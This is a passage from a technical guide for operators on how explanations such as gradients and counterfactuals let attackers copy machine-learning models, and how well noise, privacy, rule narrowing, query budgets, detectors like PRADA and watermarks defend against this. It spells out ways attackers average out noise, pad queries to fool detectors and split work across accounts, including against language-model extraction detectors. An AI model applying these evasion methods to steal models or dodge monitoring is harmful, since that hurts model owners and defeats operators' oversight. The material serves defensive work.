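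A genuine applicant can't choose to be near the decision boundary, and one the model refuses with near certainty receives only a row of zeros as the reason. Rounding to two significant figures instead of three decimal places would give that applicant a useful answer, but it would also restore the attack. At (10, 10, 0), the entries would be in the ratio 91 to −45 to 23, close to the true ratio of 4 to −2 to 1.

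### Noise

Suppose the service adds a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every entry of the gradient. If the attacker sends the same input n times and each answer contains fresh noise, the average has a standard deviation of

σ / √n

Noise of 0.5 therefore falls to 0.05 after 100 queries and to 0.005 after 10,000.

Noise can mislead an honest customer, who asks for each explanation only once. At the decision boundary of the three-weight model, the true gradient is (0.5, −0.25, 0.125). With noise of 0.5, the first entry has the wrong sign 16% of the time, the second 31% and the third 40%. Noise of this size makes the explanation unreliable for the customer, while an attacker just needs more queries to recover the gradient.

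Fixing the noise for each input, for example by generating it from a secret key and the input, makes repeated queries return the same answer, but an attacker can still average over neighbouring inputs, because in a ReLU network they share a gradient. Near (2, 1), the two-unit network used earlier has a gradient of (1, 5). Four slightly different inputs might return (1.6, 4.7), (0.7, 5.6), (1.4, 5.3) and (0.6, 5.1), which average to about (1.1, 5.2). The attacker can use as many neighbours as the region contains. If the service returns gradients of scores, the attacker first converts them into differences between logit gradients.

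The service could go further and use the same noise throughout each linear region, but an attacker could still average out the noise in a two-layer network. In such a network, a hidden unit causes the same jump in the gradient, apart from the sign, wherever a line crosses its boundary. The attacker can therefore cross the boundary between many different pairs of regions and average the jumps. In a linear model, which has only one region, the fixed noise would give every user the same wrong explanation.

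Attacks that train a surrogate don't need repeated queries at all. If η is the noise, the expected gradient loss is

E‖∇ₓf(x) + η − ∇ₓf̂(x)‖² = ‖∇ₓf(x) − ∇ₓf̂(x)‖² + dσ²

The last term doesn't depend on the surrogate, so on average the noise doesn't change which surrogate fits best. The surrogate needs more training examples before the errors cancel, but it still moves towards the target.

Noise therefore only increases the number of queries an attacker needs, but it can increase it enough that the explanation offers no advantage over the scores. Reducing the error to ε takes about (σ/ε)² repeated gradient queries, while finite differences take d + 1 precise score queries for a model with d features. With noise σ = 0.5 and a desired error ε = 0.05, the attacker needs 100 gradient queries. A loan model with 20 features needs only 21 score queries, so the attacker would ignore the noisy gradient.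 An MNIST model needs 785 score queries, so the attacker would still use the gradient, although a desired error of 0.01 would take 2,500 gradient queries and make the scores the better choice. The same noise thus protects models with few features better than models that take large images.

### Tests of noisy explanations

Yan and colleagues tested a simple perturbation against DMEAE, their data-free attack on Grad-CAM and LIME maps. The perturbation changed the attack's accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues compare it to the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every value up or down by the same small amount. They observe that a visible change to a map may still leave the structure that the attack uses.

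The defences with better results protect a different kind of explanation, called a counterfactual. This is a nearby input that would have received another decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income. It helps an attacker because it shows where the decision boundary lies. *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (Ezzeddine, 2024) proposed both a defence and an attack that trains a surrogate on counterfactuals. In the defence, the service produces counterfactuals with a generator network trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the defence lowered the surrogate's agreement with the target towards the level of an attack without counterfactuals.

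*On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, 2025) measured how this protection varies with the noise. One target model used eight features to predict whether a house price was above or below the median. The attacker didn't know the distribution of the data and sent between 50 and 1,000 random inputs.

| Noise level in the explainer | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
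|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 72% |

Half the houses fall on each side of the median, so a surrogate that guesses would agree with an accurate target about half the time. At the highest noise level, the attacker's surrogate did no better than guessing with the smallest query budget and reached 72% agreement with the largest. Without noise, it reached 70% agreement with only 50 queries.

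The noise also made the explanations worse. Without noise, changing an input to its counterfactual raised the model's score for the desired class by 0.488 on average. At the highest noise level, the rise was only 0.055, so most users who made the suggested change would probably have received the same decision as before. The counterfactuals also became less realistic, and their error against the training data's usual patterns rose from 0.113 to 1.116. At the lowest noise level, the best surrogate lost only two points of agreement.

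Unlike noise on gradients, the service adds this noise while training the explainer. The finished generator can therefore return the same poor counterfactual every time, so the attacker can't average the noise away. But the attacker can send each counterfactual back as a new query and learn which side of the boundary it really lies on. All four settings in the 2025 experiment included counterfactuals, so it doesn't show how much the attacker gains from having them.

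### Privacy for training records

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect what comes out of a procedure. Let A be a training procedure that uses random noise, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses (this ε is unrelated to the error above). Smaller values make it harder to tell from the trained model whether a person's record was in the training data. The usual method for neural networks limits each example's influence on a training step and adds noise to it.

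Differentially private training does not hide the model. Suppose it turns the weights (2, −1, 0.5) into (2.1, −0.9, 0.4). The service computes every answer from those fixed weights, so an attacker can recover them with one precise gradient query, just as before. The owner could publish all the weights without weakening the privacy guarantee, because nothing computed from a private model can reveal more about the training records than the guarantee allows. Oksuz and colleagues also conclude that an attacker can still extract a differentially private model.

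Private training did lower agreement slightly in the housing experiment. Ezzeddine and colleagues added noise when training the target but not the explainer. The best surrogate then agreed with the target on 76% of test inputs at a noise level of 0.1 and 75% at 0.5, compared with 80% without noise. The formal guarantee of private training doesn't imply this drop. Any loss of accuracy also affects every customer, including those who never ask for an explanation. On a second task, detecting from brain recordings whether a person's eyes were closed, the highest noise level lowered the target's accuracy from 94% to 85%.

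Differential privacy can also apply to the explanation itself. *XRAND* adds randomness to feature explanations such as SHAP, so an attacker can't be sure which features matter most. It aims to stop attackers from using those features to plant a hidden trigger in a malware classifier, and Oksuz and colleagues list it as untested against extraction. DAIS's *Efficient Attacks Using Side-channels*, from a military research programme, describes a differentially private defence that limits how much an explanation helps an attacker estimate a gradient. Estimating gradients is closer to what DFME does, but the description concerns attacks that fool a model rather than extract it, and gives no figures.

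Guarantees of this kind weaken with every query. An answer with a privacy parameter of 0.1 can change the odds between two possible explanations by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. After 100 independent answers of this kind, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000. An operator relying on such a guarantee therefore also has to decide how many answers it should cover.

### Clipping and masking

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. They tuned the settings of methods that have them. For the others, including plain gradients, they clipped the largest values, then set small values to zero (masking), then added random noise to the remaining values. They report that their changes reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%.

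Membership leakage concerns which images were in the training data, so it is not evidence about extraction. A membership attacker looks for small statistical differences between the explanations of training images and those of other images. Clipping can hide these differences by removing unusually large values, but it may hardly affect the general direction of the slope, which an extraction attacker needs.

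The four-pixel "cat" image from the beginning has the gradient (0.6, −0.2, 0, 0.1). Limiting the values to between −0.2 and 0.2 gives (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0.1), and then setting values with magnitude below 0.15 to zero gives (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0). The cosine similarity between this and the original gradient is still 0.88. Adding noise would lower the similarity, but the attacker could average the noise away.

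Ben Hmida and colleagues report that these changes reduce explanation utility by no more than 3.3% on average, but they measure utility by stability, meaning how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A blank map would therefore get a perfect score. In one test on traffic signs, adding noise alone improved the stability score of saliency maps by 88%, while masking alone more than doubled their instability. Neither result shows whether the maps still describe the model. They considered measuring this too, using a faithfulness metric, but dropped it because its values varied too widely between methods.

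An operator can check a reduced explanation's faithfulness more directly by hiding the features it ranks highest and measuring how far the model's score falls. If hiding the full explanation's top features lowers the score much more, the reduction has removed information that users need.

### Reasons in words

Some operators have to explain their decisions. In 2022, the director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that the law entitles every applicant refused credit to a specific explanation (quoted in Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025). Their paper, *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, proposes Faithful Defense, which gives true reasons that are narrower than the rules the model uses.

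Faithful Defense works for models made of if-then rules. Suppose one rule refuses anyone with an income below $5,000. If the service gives this rule as the reason, an attacker learns the decision for everyone with such an income. With Faithful Defense, the service might instead give the reason as "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". This is true, since everyone who fits that description is refused, but it covers far fewer people.

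The service adds up to a fixed number of extra conditions that the applicant meets, choosing the combination that matches the fewest people in its training data. A simple version of this search, which adds whichever condition excludes the most people at each step, usually takes less than a tenth of a second. If an earlier explanation covers a new applicant, the service returns it again, so the attacker learns nothing more from it.

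Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit data sets with up to 2,000 queries and three extra conditions per explanation. One attacker chose queries at random, one used active learning to find informative queries, and one changed a single feature to just outside the limits given in an explanation. The attackers avoided inputs that an earlier explanation covered and added the explanations to the surrogate as rules.

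On two of the data sets, surrogates usually made more errors under Faithful Defense than when the service returned the full rule or added random conditions. Sometimes they did no better than surrogates trained without explanations. The advantage of Faithful Defense was less clear on the third data set, of loan applications. After the first 1,000 queries, LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better than Faithful Defense against the attacker who changed one feature at a time, partly because LIME's explanations were inaccurate. When Zhong and colleagues used them as rules, the result was a refusal for between 3% and 20% of the people whom the model would have accepted.

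This makes the explanation less clear to the user. An applicant who reads the example above may think that turning 21 would help, although the income rule would still apply. Zhong and colleagues suggest telling applicants that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but applicants still wouldn't know which of the stated conditions are unnecessary.

None of the three attackers tried to remove the extra conditions by comparing explanations, so the published results don't show how well the defence would resist this. If one applicant is told "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under" and another is told "income below $5,000 and no savings", the shared condition is probably the real rule. The attacker can test it with an applicant over 20 who has savings and an income below $5,000. Explanations from different rules would complicate the comparison, and the defence's reuse of old explanations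 would slow it down.

The method has no direct equivalent for image classifiers, because a neural network has no short list of rules that could supply a true reason for its output. An operator can still replace the saliency map with a phrase chosen from a fixed set. A choice among 16 phrases reveals at most four bits, which is almost useless for gradient matching, but someone has to check that each phrase is true of the model.

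### Attackers who adapt

Defences look strongest against an attacker who doesn't react to them. Oksuz and colleagues list 12 defences relevant to explanation-based attacks, but only three both change the explanation and were tested against extraction: the perturbation used against DMEAE, the private counterfactuals and Faithful Defense. None of the tests involved an attacker training on raw input gradients, so there is still no published figure for how rounding, clipping or added noise would affect gradient matching or MEGEX. The nearest evidence comes from the earlier experiments with SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which process the gradient for other reasons.

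Oksuz and colleagues also warn that researchers often test defenses against a fixed attacker, while a real attacker could adapt by combining repeated noisy answers or computing explanations independently. One exception is an experiment by Magara and colleagues, who let the attacker replace LIME's withheld bin edges.

A service that reduces the detail in one output can still reveal the same information through another. In tests of membership inference, a defence called MemGuard altered the scores but not the explanations, and attacks that used the explanations still worked well. Similarly, a service that returns the gradient's signs in one map and its sizes in another reveals the full gradient. Precise scores also let an attacker estimate the gradient using finite differences.

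Degrading the predictions as well would make that harder, but it would make the service even less useful. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested several attacks against a service that randomly changed 10% of its predicted labels. The paper's own attack remained the strongest, while the defence made the service less accurate. For a two-class model that is right 95% of the time, changing one label in ten would reduce accuracy to 86%. If the service randomly decided whether to change the label each time it received a request, an attacker could send every input three times and take the majority answer, which would leave only 2.8% of labels changed.

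An operator should therefore test the defence against a simulated attacker that adapts to it. This attacker should average the answers for neighbouring inputs, look for inputs near the decision boundary, and apply the service's rounding or masking to the surrogate's gradients before matching them to the returned explanations. It should also combine the scores with every format the service offers. If it still needs about as many queries as the best attack without explanations, returning less detail has removed most of the explanation's value to an attacker. The operator can then check how useful the explanation still is to users.

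## Limiting who may ask, and how often

An operator can also leave the explanation as it is and restrict access to it. The service can cap the number of explanations per customer, charge more for them, explain only certain inputs, or reserve full detail for auditors. Few researchers have tested these measures against attacks that use explanations. Oksuz and colleagues rate the evidence for query budgets and monitoring as partial or indirect, and list access control only as a proposal. An operator therefore has to estimate how well these measures protect a model mostly from the number of queries the attacks need.

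### Separate budgets and prices

A service that sets a single limit on requests treats a label and a full gradient as equally risky. In a test by Milli and colleagues, copying a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 took 10,000 prediction queries or 100 gradient queries. A limit of 1,000 requests per customer would stop the first attack but allow ten times the queries needed for the second. The service could instead set separate limits, such as 1,000 predictions and 20 explanations per customer.

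Both budgets should cover the model's whole time in service. Attackers can store the answers they receive, so 100 explanations a month add up to 1,200 in a year. Retraining the model makes old answers less useful, but only where the new model behaves differently.

A higher price can cancel the money that explanations save an attacker. Suppose an attack needs N_p queries with predictions alone, at price p each, or N_e queries with explanations. The explanations stop saving money once each explained query costs more than

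p · N_p / N_e

In the earlier hypothetical audit, the attacker needed 10,000 prediction queries or 2,000 explained ones, so the two attacks cost the same if an explained query is priced at five times a prediction. This break-even price is higher for MEGEX, which needs an explanation for only one query in six. If MEGEX takes 2.5 million queries and the prediction-only attack takes 20 million, the break-even price is 43 times that of a prediction. If the comparison uses DFME's original results instead, it is at most about 19 times.

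Even when explanations are priced higher, an attack often costs too little to deter anyone. At $1 per 1,000 predictions, the prediction-only attack in the audit costs $10, so the higher price only raises the cost of the attack with explanations to $10 too. Honest customers also pay the higher price for every explanation they need.

### Setting a budget from a fidelity curve

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) gives the kind of curve an operator needs, but for counterfactuals instead of gradients. The target networks predicted income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS) and credit card default. Each query returned a prediction and one counterfactual, and the attacker trained a surrogate on both. The table shows average fidelity over ten runs in which the attacker had data like the target's and knew its architecture.

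| Data set | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89.0% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 94.2% | 81.3% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 87.1% | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 71.4% (1,192 queries) |
| Credit card default | 97.1% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 88.5% (4,948 queries) |

The surrogates improved little after the first 250 queries, so a limit of several hundred would hardly protect these models.

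The last column probably makes the counterfactuals look more valuable than they are. The prediction-only surrogates were right on 76.1% of test cases for Adult and 77.9% for credit card default, almost exactly the share of people in the larger class. These surrogates therefore probably gave nearly everyone the same answer. An operator should calculate the fidelity of a constant answer and use it as the curve's baseline.

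These invented numbers continue the hypothetical audit of a ten-class image classifier. The operator considers a copy with 85% fidelity harmful, and the best attack without explanations reaches that level with 3,000 queries, so the operator first limits an attacker to 2,000 predictions in total. It then reruns the attack with gradients for some of those queries.

| Explained queries out of 2,000 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 2,000 |
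|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 80% | 81% | 82% | 84% | 86% | 90% |

The operator caps explanations at 100 in total, which leaves a margin of three points in case a real attacker has a better method. It assumes that one attacker could open five accounts, so it divides both totals by five. Each account gets 400 predictions and 20 explanations for as long as the model is in service. If the operator expected 20 accounts, each would get 100 predictions and 5 explanations. If honest customers need more than that, the operator has to return less detail or accept the risk.

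No useful query budget protects a linear model that returns its gradient, because a copy can reach 100% fidelity after a single explained query. Even withholding all explanations would not protect a linear loan model with 20 features, because 21 precise scores are enough to reconstruct it. To protect such a model, the operator has to change what the service returns.

### Explaining only some inputs

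A lender could explain a decision only to the applicant it concerns, and only after checking the application. An attacker then can't choose inputs freely, which rules out the line search in the exact attack on two-layer networks and the artificial images in MEGEX. Gradient matching depends less on choosing inputs. Ten ordinary images were enough to copy the MNIST convolutional network, so a few cooperating customers could be enough to copy a simple model.

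The rule is harder to apply to an image service, where customers can upload any picture. The operator can instead return explanations only for inputs that resemble real data. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) built such a filter against Knockoff, the attack that sends unrelated photographs. They trained a second network to distinguish the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. The filter detected up to 99% of the attack's queries.

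The test assumed that honest customers send only images like the training data. A filter can't distinguish these customers from an attacker who also has such images, and Atli and colleagues say that no detection technique available at the time, including their own, is applicable in that case. Attackers with such images also gain the most from gradient matching, so the filter stops only weaker attackers.

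A filter does less harm if it withholds only the explanation. A customer with an unusual but genuine photograph would still get a prediction, and could ask staff for the explanation.

### Full detail for auditors

Some people, such as a regulator checking for discrimination or a customer's safety team, need more detail than the public service should return. The operator can give them full gradients under a contract that forbids copying the model. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the 2025 review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* recommends different explanations for people in different roles, query restrictions, and monitoring.

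Attackers may then target the auditor's files. In the hypothetical audit, an attacker who steals 2,000 stored gradients, with their inputs and scores, could build a copy with 90% fidelity without sending any queries, so query budgets and detectors can't stop this. Oksuz and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures for stored explanations, including encrypting them, giving as few people as possible access, limiting how long anyone keeps the files, and logging who opens them. The operator could also let auditors run their tests on its servers and take away only the results.

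### How PRADA detects extraction

Monitoring can reveal attackers who stay within their budgets. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed an early detector that looks at the spacing between one client's queries instead of judging each query separately. It works as follows:

1. For each new query, the detector finds the most similar earlier query that received the same label, and records the distance between them. To save memory, it compares the new query with a selection of earlier ones.
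2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and measures how closely the rest follow a bell curve. The measure, the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect fit.
3. If the statistic falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

The distances between ordinary images roughly follow a bell curve. Many attacks of that period started with a few real images and made new ones by shifting them by a fixed step, so the same distance recurred and produced a spike in the curve.

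On MNIST, a threshold of 0.96 produced no false alarms. The detector caught two such attacks after 120 and 130 queries, shortly after their 100 real images ran out. The detector needed 5,560 queries to catch an attack that began with random inputs.

Attacks were harder to detect with traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.87, the detector missed one attack because its large steps happened to resemble the spacing between natural queries. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught the attack after 440 queries, but also set off many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached.

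An attacker who knows the method can add dummy queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one. The dummy queries don't need explanations, so they would use up the prediction budget but not the explanation budget.

### Why explanations weaken this kind of detector

PRADA can't test a client until it has more than 100 distances. Milli and colleagues' surrogates needed 10 gradient queries for the MNIST network and 100 for the CIFAR-10 network, so both attacks would have finished before the first test. The exact attack on a two-layer network would be easier to detect, because its line search sends thousands of queries and keeps halving the distance between them.

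Attackers can also evade the test by sending real images. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, simulated a Knockoff attack that sent clothing images to an MNIST model, and another that sent CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 model. The distances between the attackers' images followed almost the same curve as those between honest customers' images. Real photographs from a single collection are spaced like honest queries, even when they are unrelated to the target's task. Gradient matching can use real photographs, so it should be equally hard to detect by spacing.

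PRADA checks each client separately, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can evade it. Explanations reduce the number of accounts needed. If each account stops after 100 queries, the prediction-only attack on the CIFAR-10 network needs 100 accounts, while the gradient attack needs one. Aïvodji and colleagues make a similar point about their own attack, which sends a few hundred ordinary-looking queries and doesn't adapt them to earlier answers.

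### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

D-ADD compares an account's recent queries with the target's training data. The service stores the average and spread of the training images' internal features for each class, then measures how far the account's latest images depart from them. If the difference is large, the service returns a random label. The method needs no examples of attacks and no retraining. Mei and colleagues report strong protection with little effect on honest users, whether the service returns scores or labels. But they assume that honest queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do, so the method, like the filter of Atli and colleagues, can miss an attacker whose queries also resemble that data.

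*Model-Guardian* (2025) addresses data-free attacks on image classifiers. Its detector learns to separate real images from artificial ones made by a data-free attack and by two kinds of image generator. The detector should be more relevant to MEGEX than to gradient matching with real images.

The most detailed recent figures come from language models. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) compare a window of incoming text queries with past honest traffic. They convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector's score is the sum of the average similarities within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. If all three averages are 0.6, the score is 0. If the average between the sets falls to 0.5, the score rises to 0.2. They set the alarm threshold by comparing honest traffic with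 other honest traffic.

The table compares the detector with a version of PRADA that Liu and colleagues adapted to text, showing how often each raised an alarm on windows of 1,500 queries.

| Share of attack queries in the window | New detector | Adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

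On a service that handles 1,000 such windows a day, the new detector would raise about three false alarms, and the adapted PRADA would raise 73. A version of PRADA closer to the original raised alarms for 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms did not help tell the two groups apart.

A window can combine queries from many accounts, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide by splitting queries between them, but honest queries then dilute the attack. In a test on five of the 14 pairs of attack and honest traffic, the detector caught only 1.2% of windows with 5% attack queries when each window held 100 queries, compared with 74.4% when each held 1,500, of which 75 were attack queries. Ten gradient queries would make up 0.7% of a 1,500-query window, far below any share Liu and colleagues tested. None of their attacks used explanations or images.

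The detector also depends on records of past traffic that are free of attack queries. When attack queries made up 5% of the supposedly honest records, false alarms rose to 62.7%. An operator who starts monitoring after an attack has begun could therefore mistake honest customers for attackers.

When an alarm goes off, the operator can suspend explanations for the accounts involved and keep returning predictions while someone investigates. A false alarm then harms an honest customer less than a blocked account or a random label would.

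### Proving a theft afterwards

A watermark can help the owner prove that a model was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. *DAWN* (2019) changes the answers to a small share of queries. A surrogate trained on those answers learns some of the false ones, and the owner can later check whether a suspect model repeats them. An independently trained model would be unlikely to repeat many of them.

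An attacker who sends fewer queries receives fewer of the false answers that serve as marks. If the service changes one answer in 200, an attacker who sends 10,000 prediction queries receives about 50 false answers, while one who sends 100 gradient queries receives none or perhaps one, which is too few to prove theft. The service would also have to change the saliency map to match each false label. If the map still describes the true class, the attacker may notice the mismatch and discard the answer.

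Other ownership tests don't change the model's answers. The owner compares the suspect model with the original on inputs where an independent model would probably answer differently, such as images that the original gets wrong. A surrogate trained on gradients might be easier to identify, because it was trained to match the original's gradients as well as its answers. If the suspect model returns scores, the owner could estimate its gradients by finite differences.

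Evidence is lacking on whether watermarks survive in surrogates trained on explanations. The tests of *DAWN* used two attacks, one trained on labels and the other on scores. None of the 12 defences that Oksuz and colleagues list is a watermark or ownership test. An operator should therefore use explanations to copy its own model and check whether the mark survives before relying on it.

All these methods require access to the suspect model, so, as Aïvodji and colleagues point out, watermarks don't help against a thief who uses the copy only internally. They are most useful against a competitor who sells access to the copy.

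### What the law requires a provider to explain

Some operators can't withhold explanations altogether, because people have a legal right to them. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused someone a contract after an automated credit check.

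The Court held that the person can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula, such as the algorithm, does not meet that standard. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

Trade secrets do not automatically override this right. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An official body may therefore receive the full technical detail without every applicant receiving it.

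Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them and rely on a high-risk AI system, in areas such as employment or credit. They can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date it would apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the original date may still apply to it, and an operator should check which date applies before relying on the delay.

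In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice that either gives the reasons or tells applicants they have a right to obtain them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must be specific and reflect the factors the lender actually used. The official commentary says more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also says the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The Fair Credit Reporting Act can require the lender to disclose a credit score it used, but that is one number for the whole person.

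None of these rules explicitly requires a gradient or a number for each feature. A lender with a logistic model could probably comply by naming the main factors and, in the EU, describing a change that would have altered the decision. But such a change is a counterfactual, and Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Otto and colleagues that recovers a linear classifier exactly from a small number of precise counterfactuals. The lender should therefore round the suggested changes and give them only to applicants who have a real decision to question.
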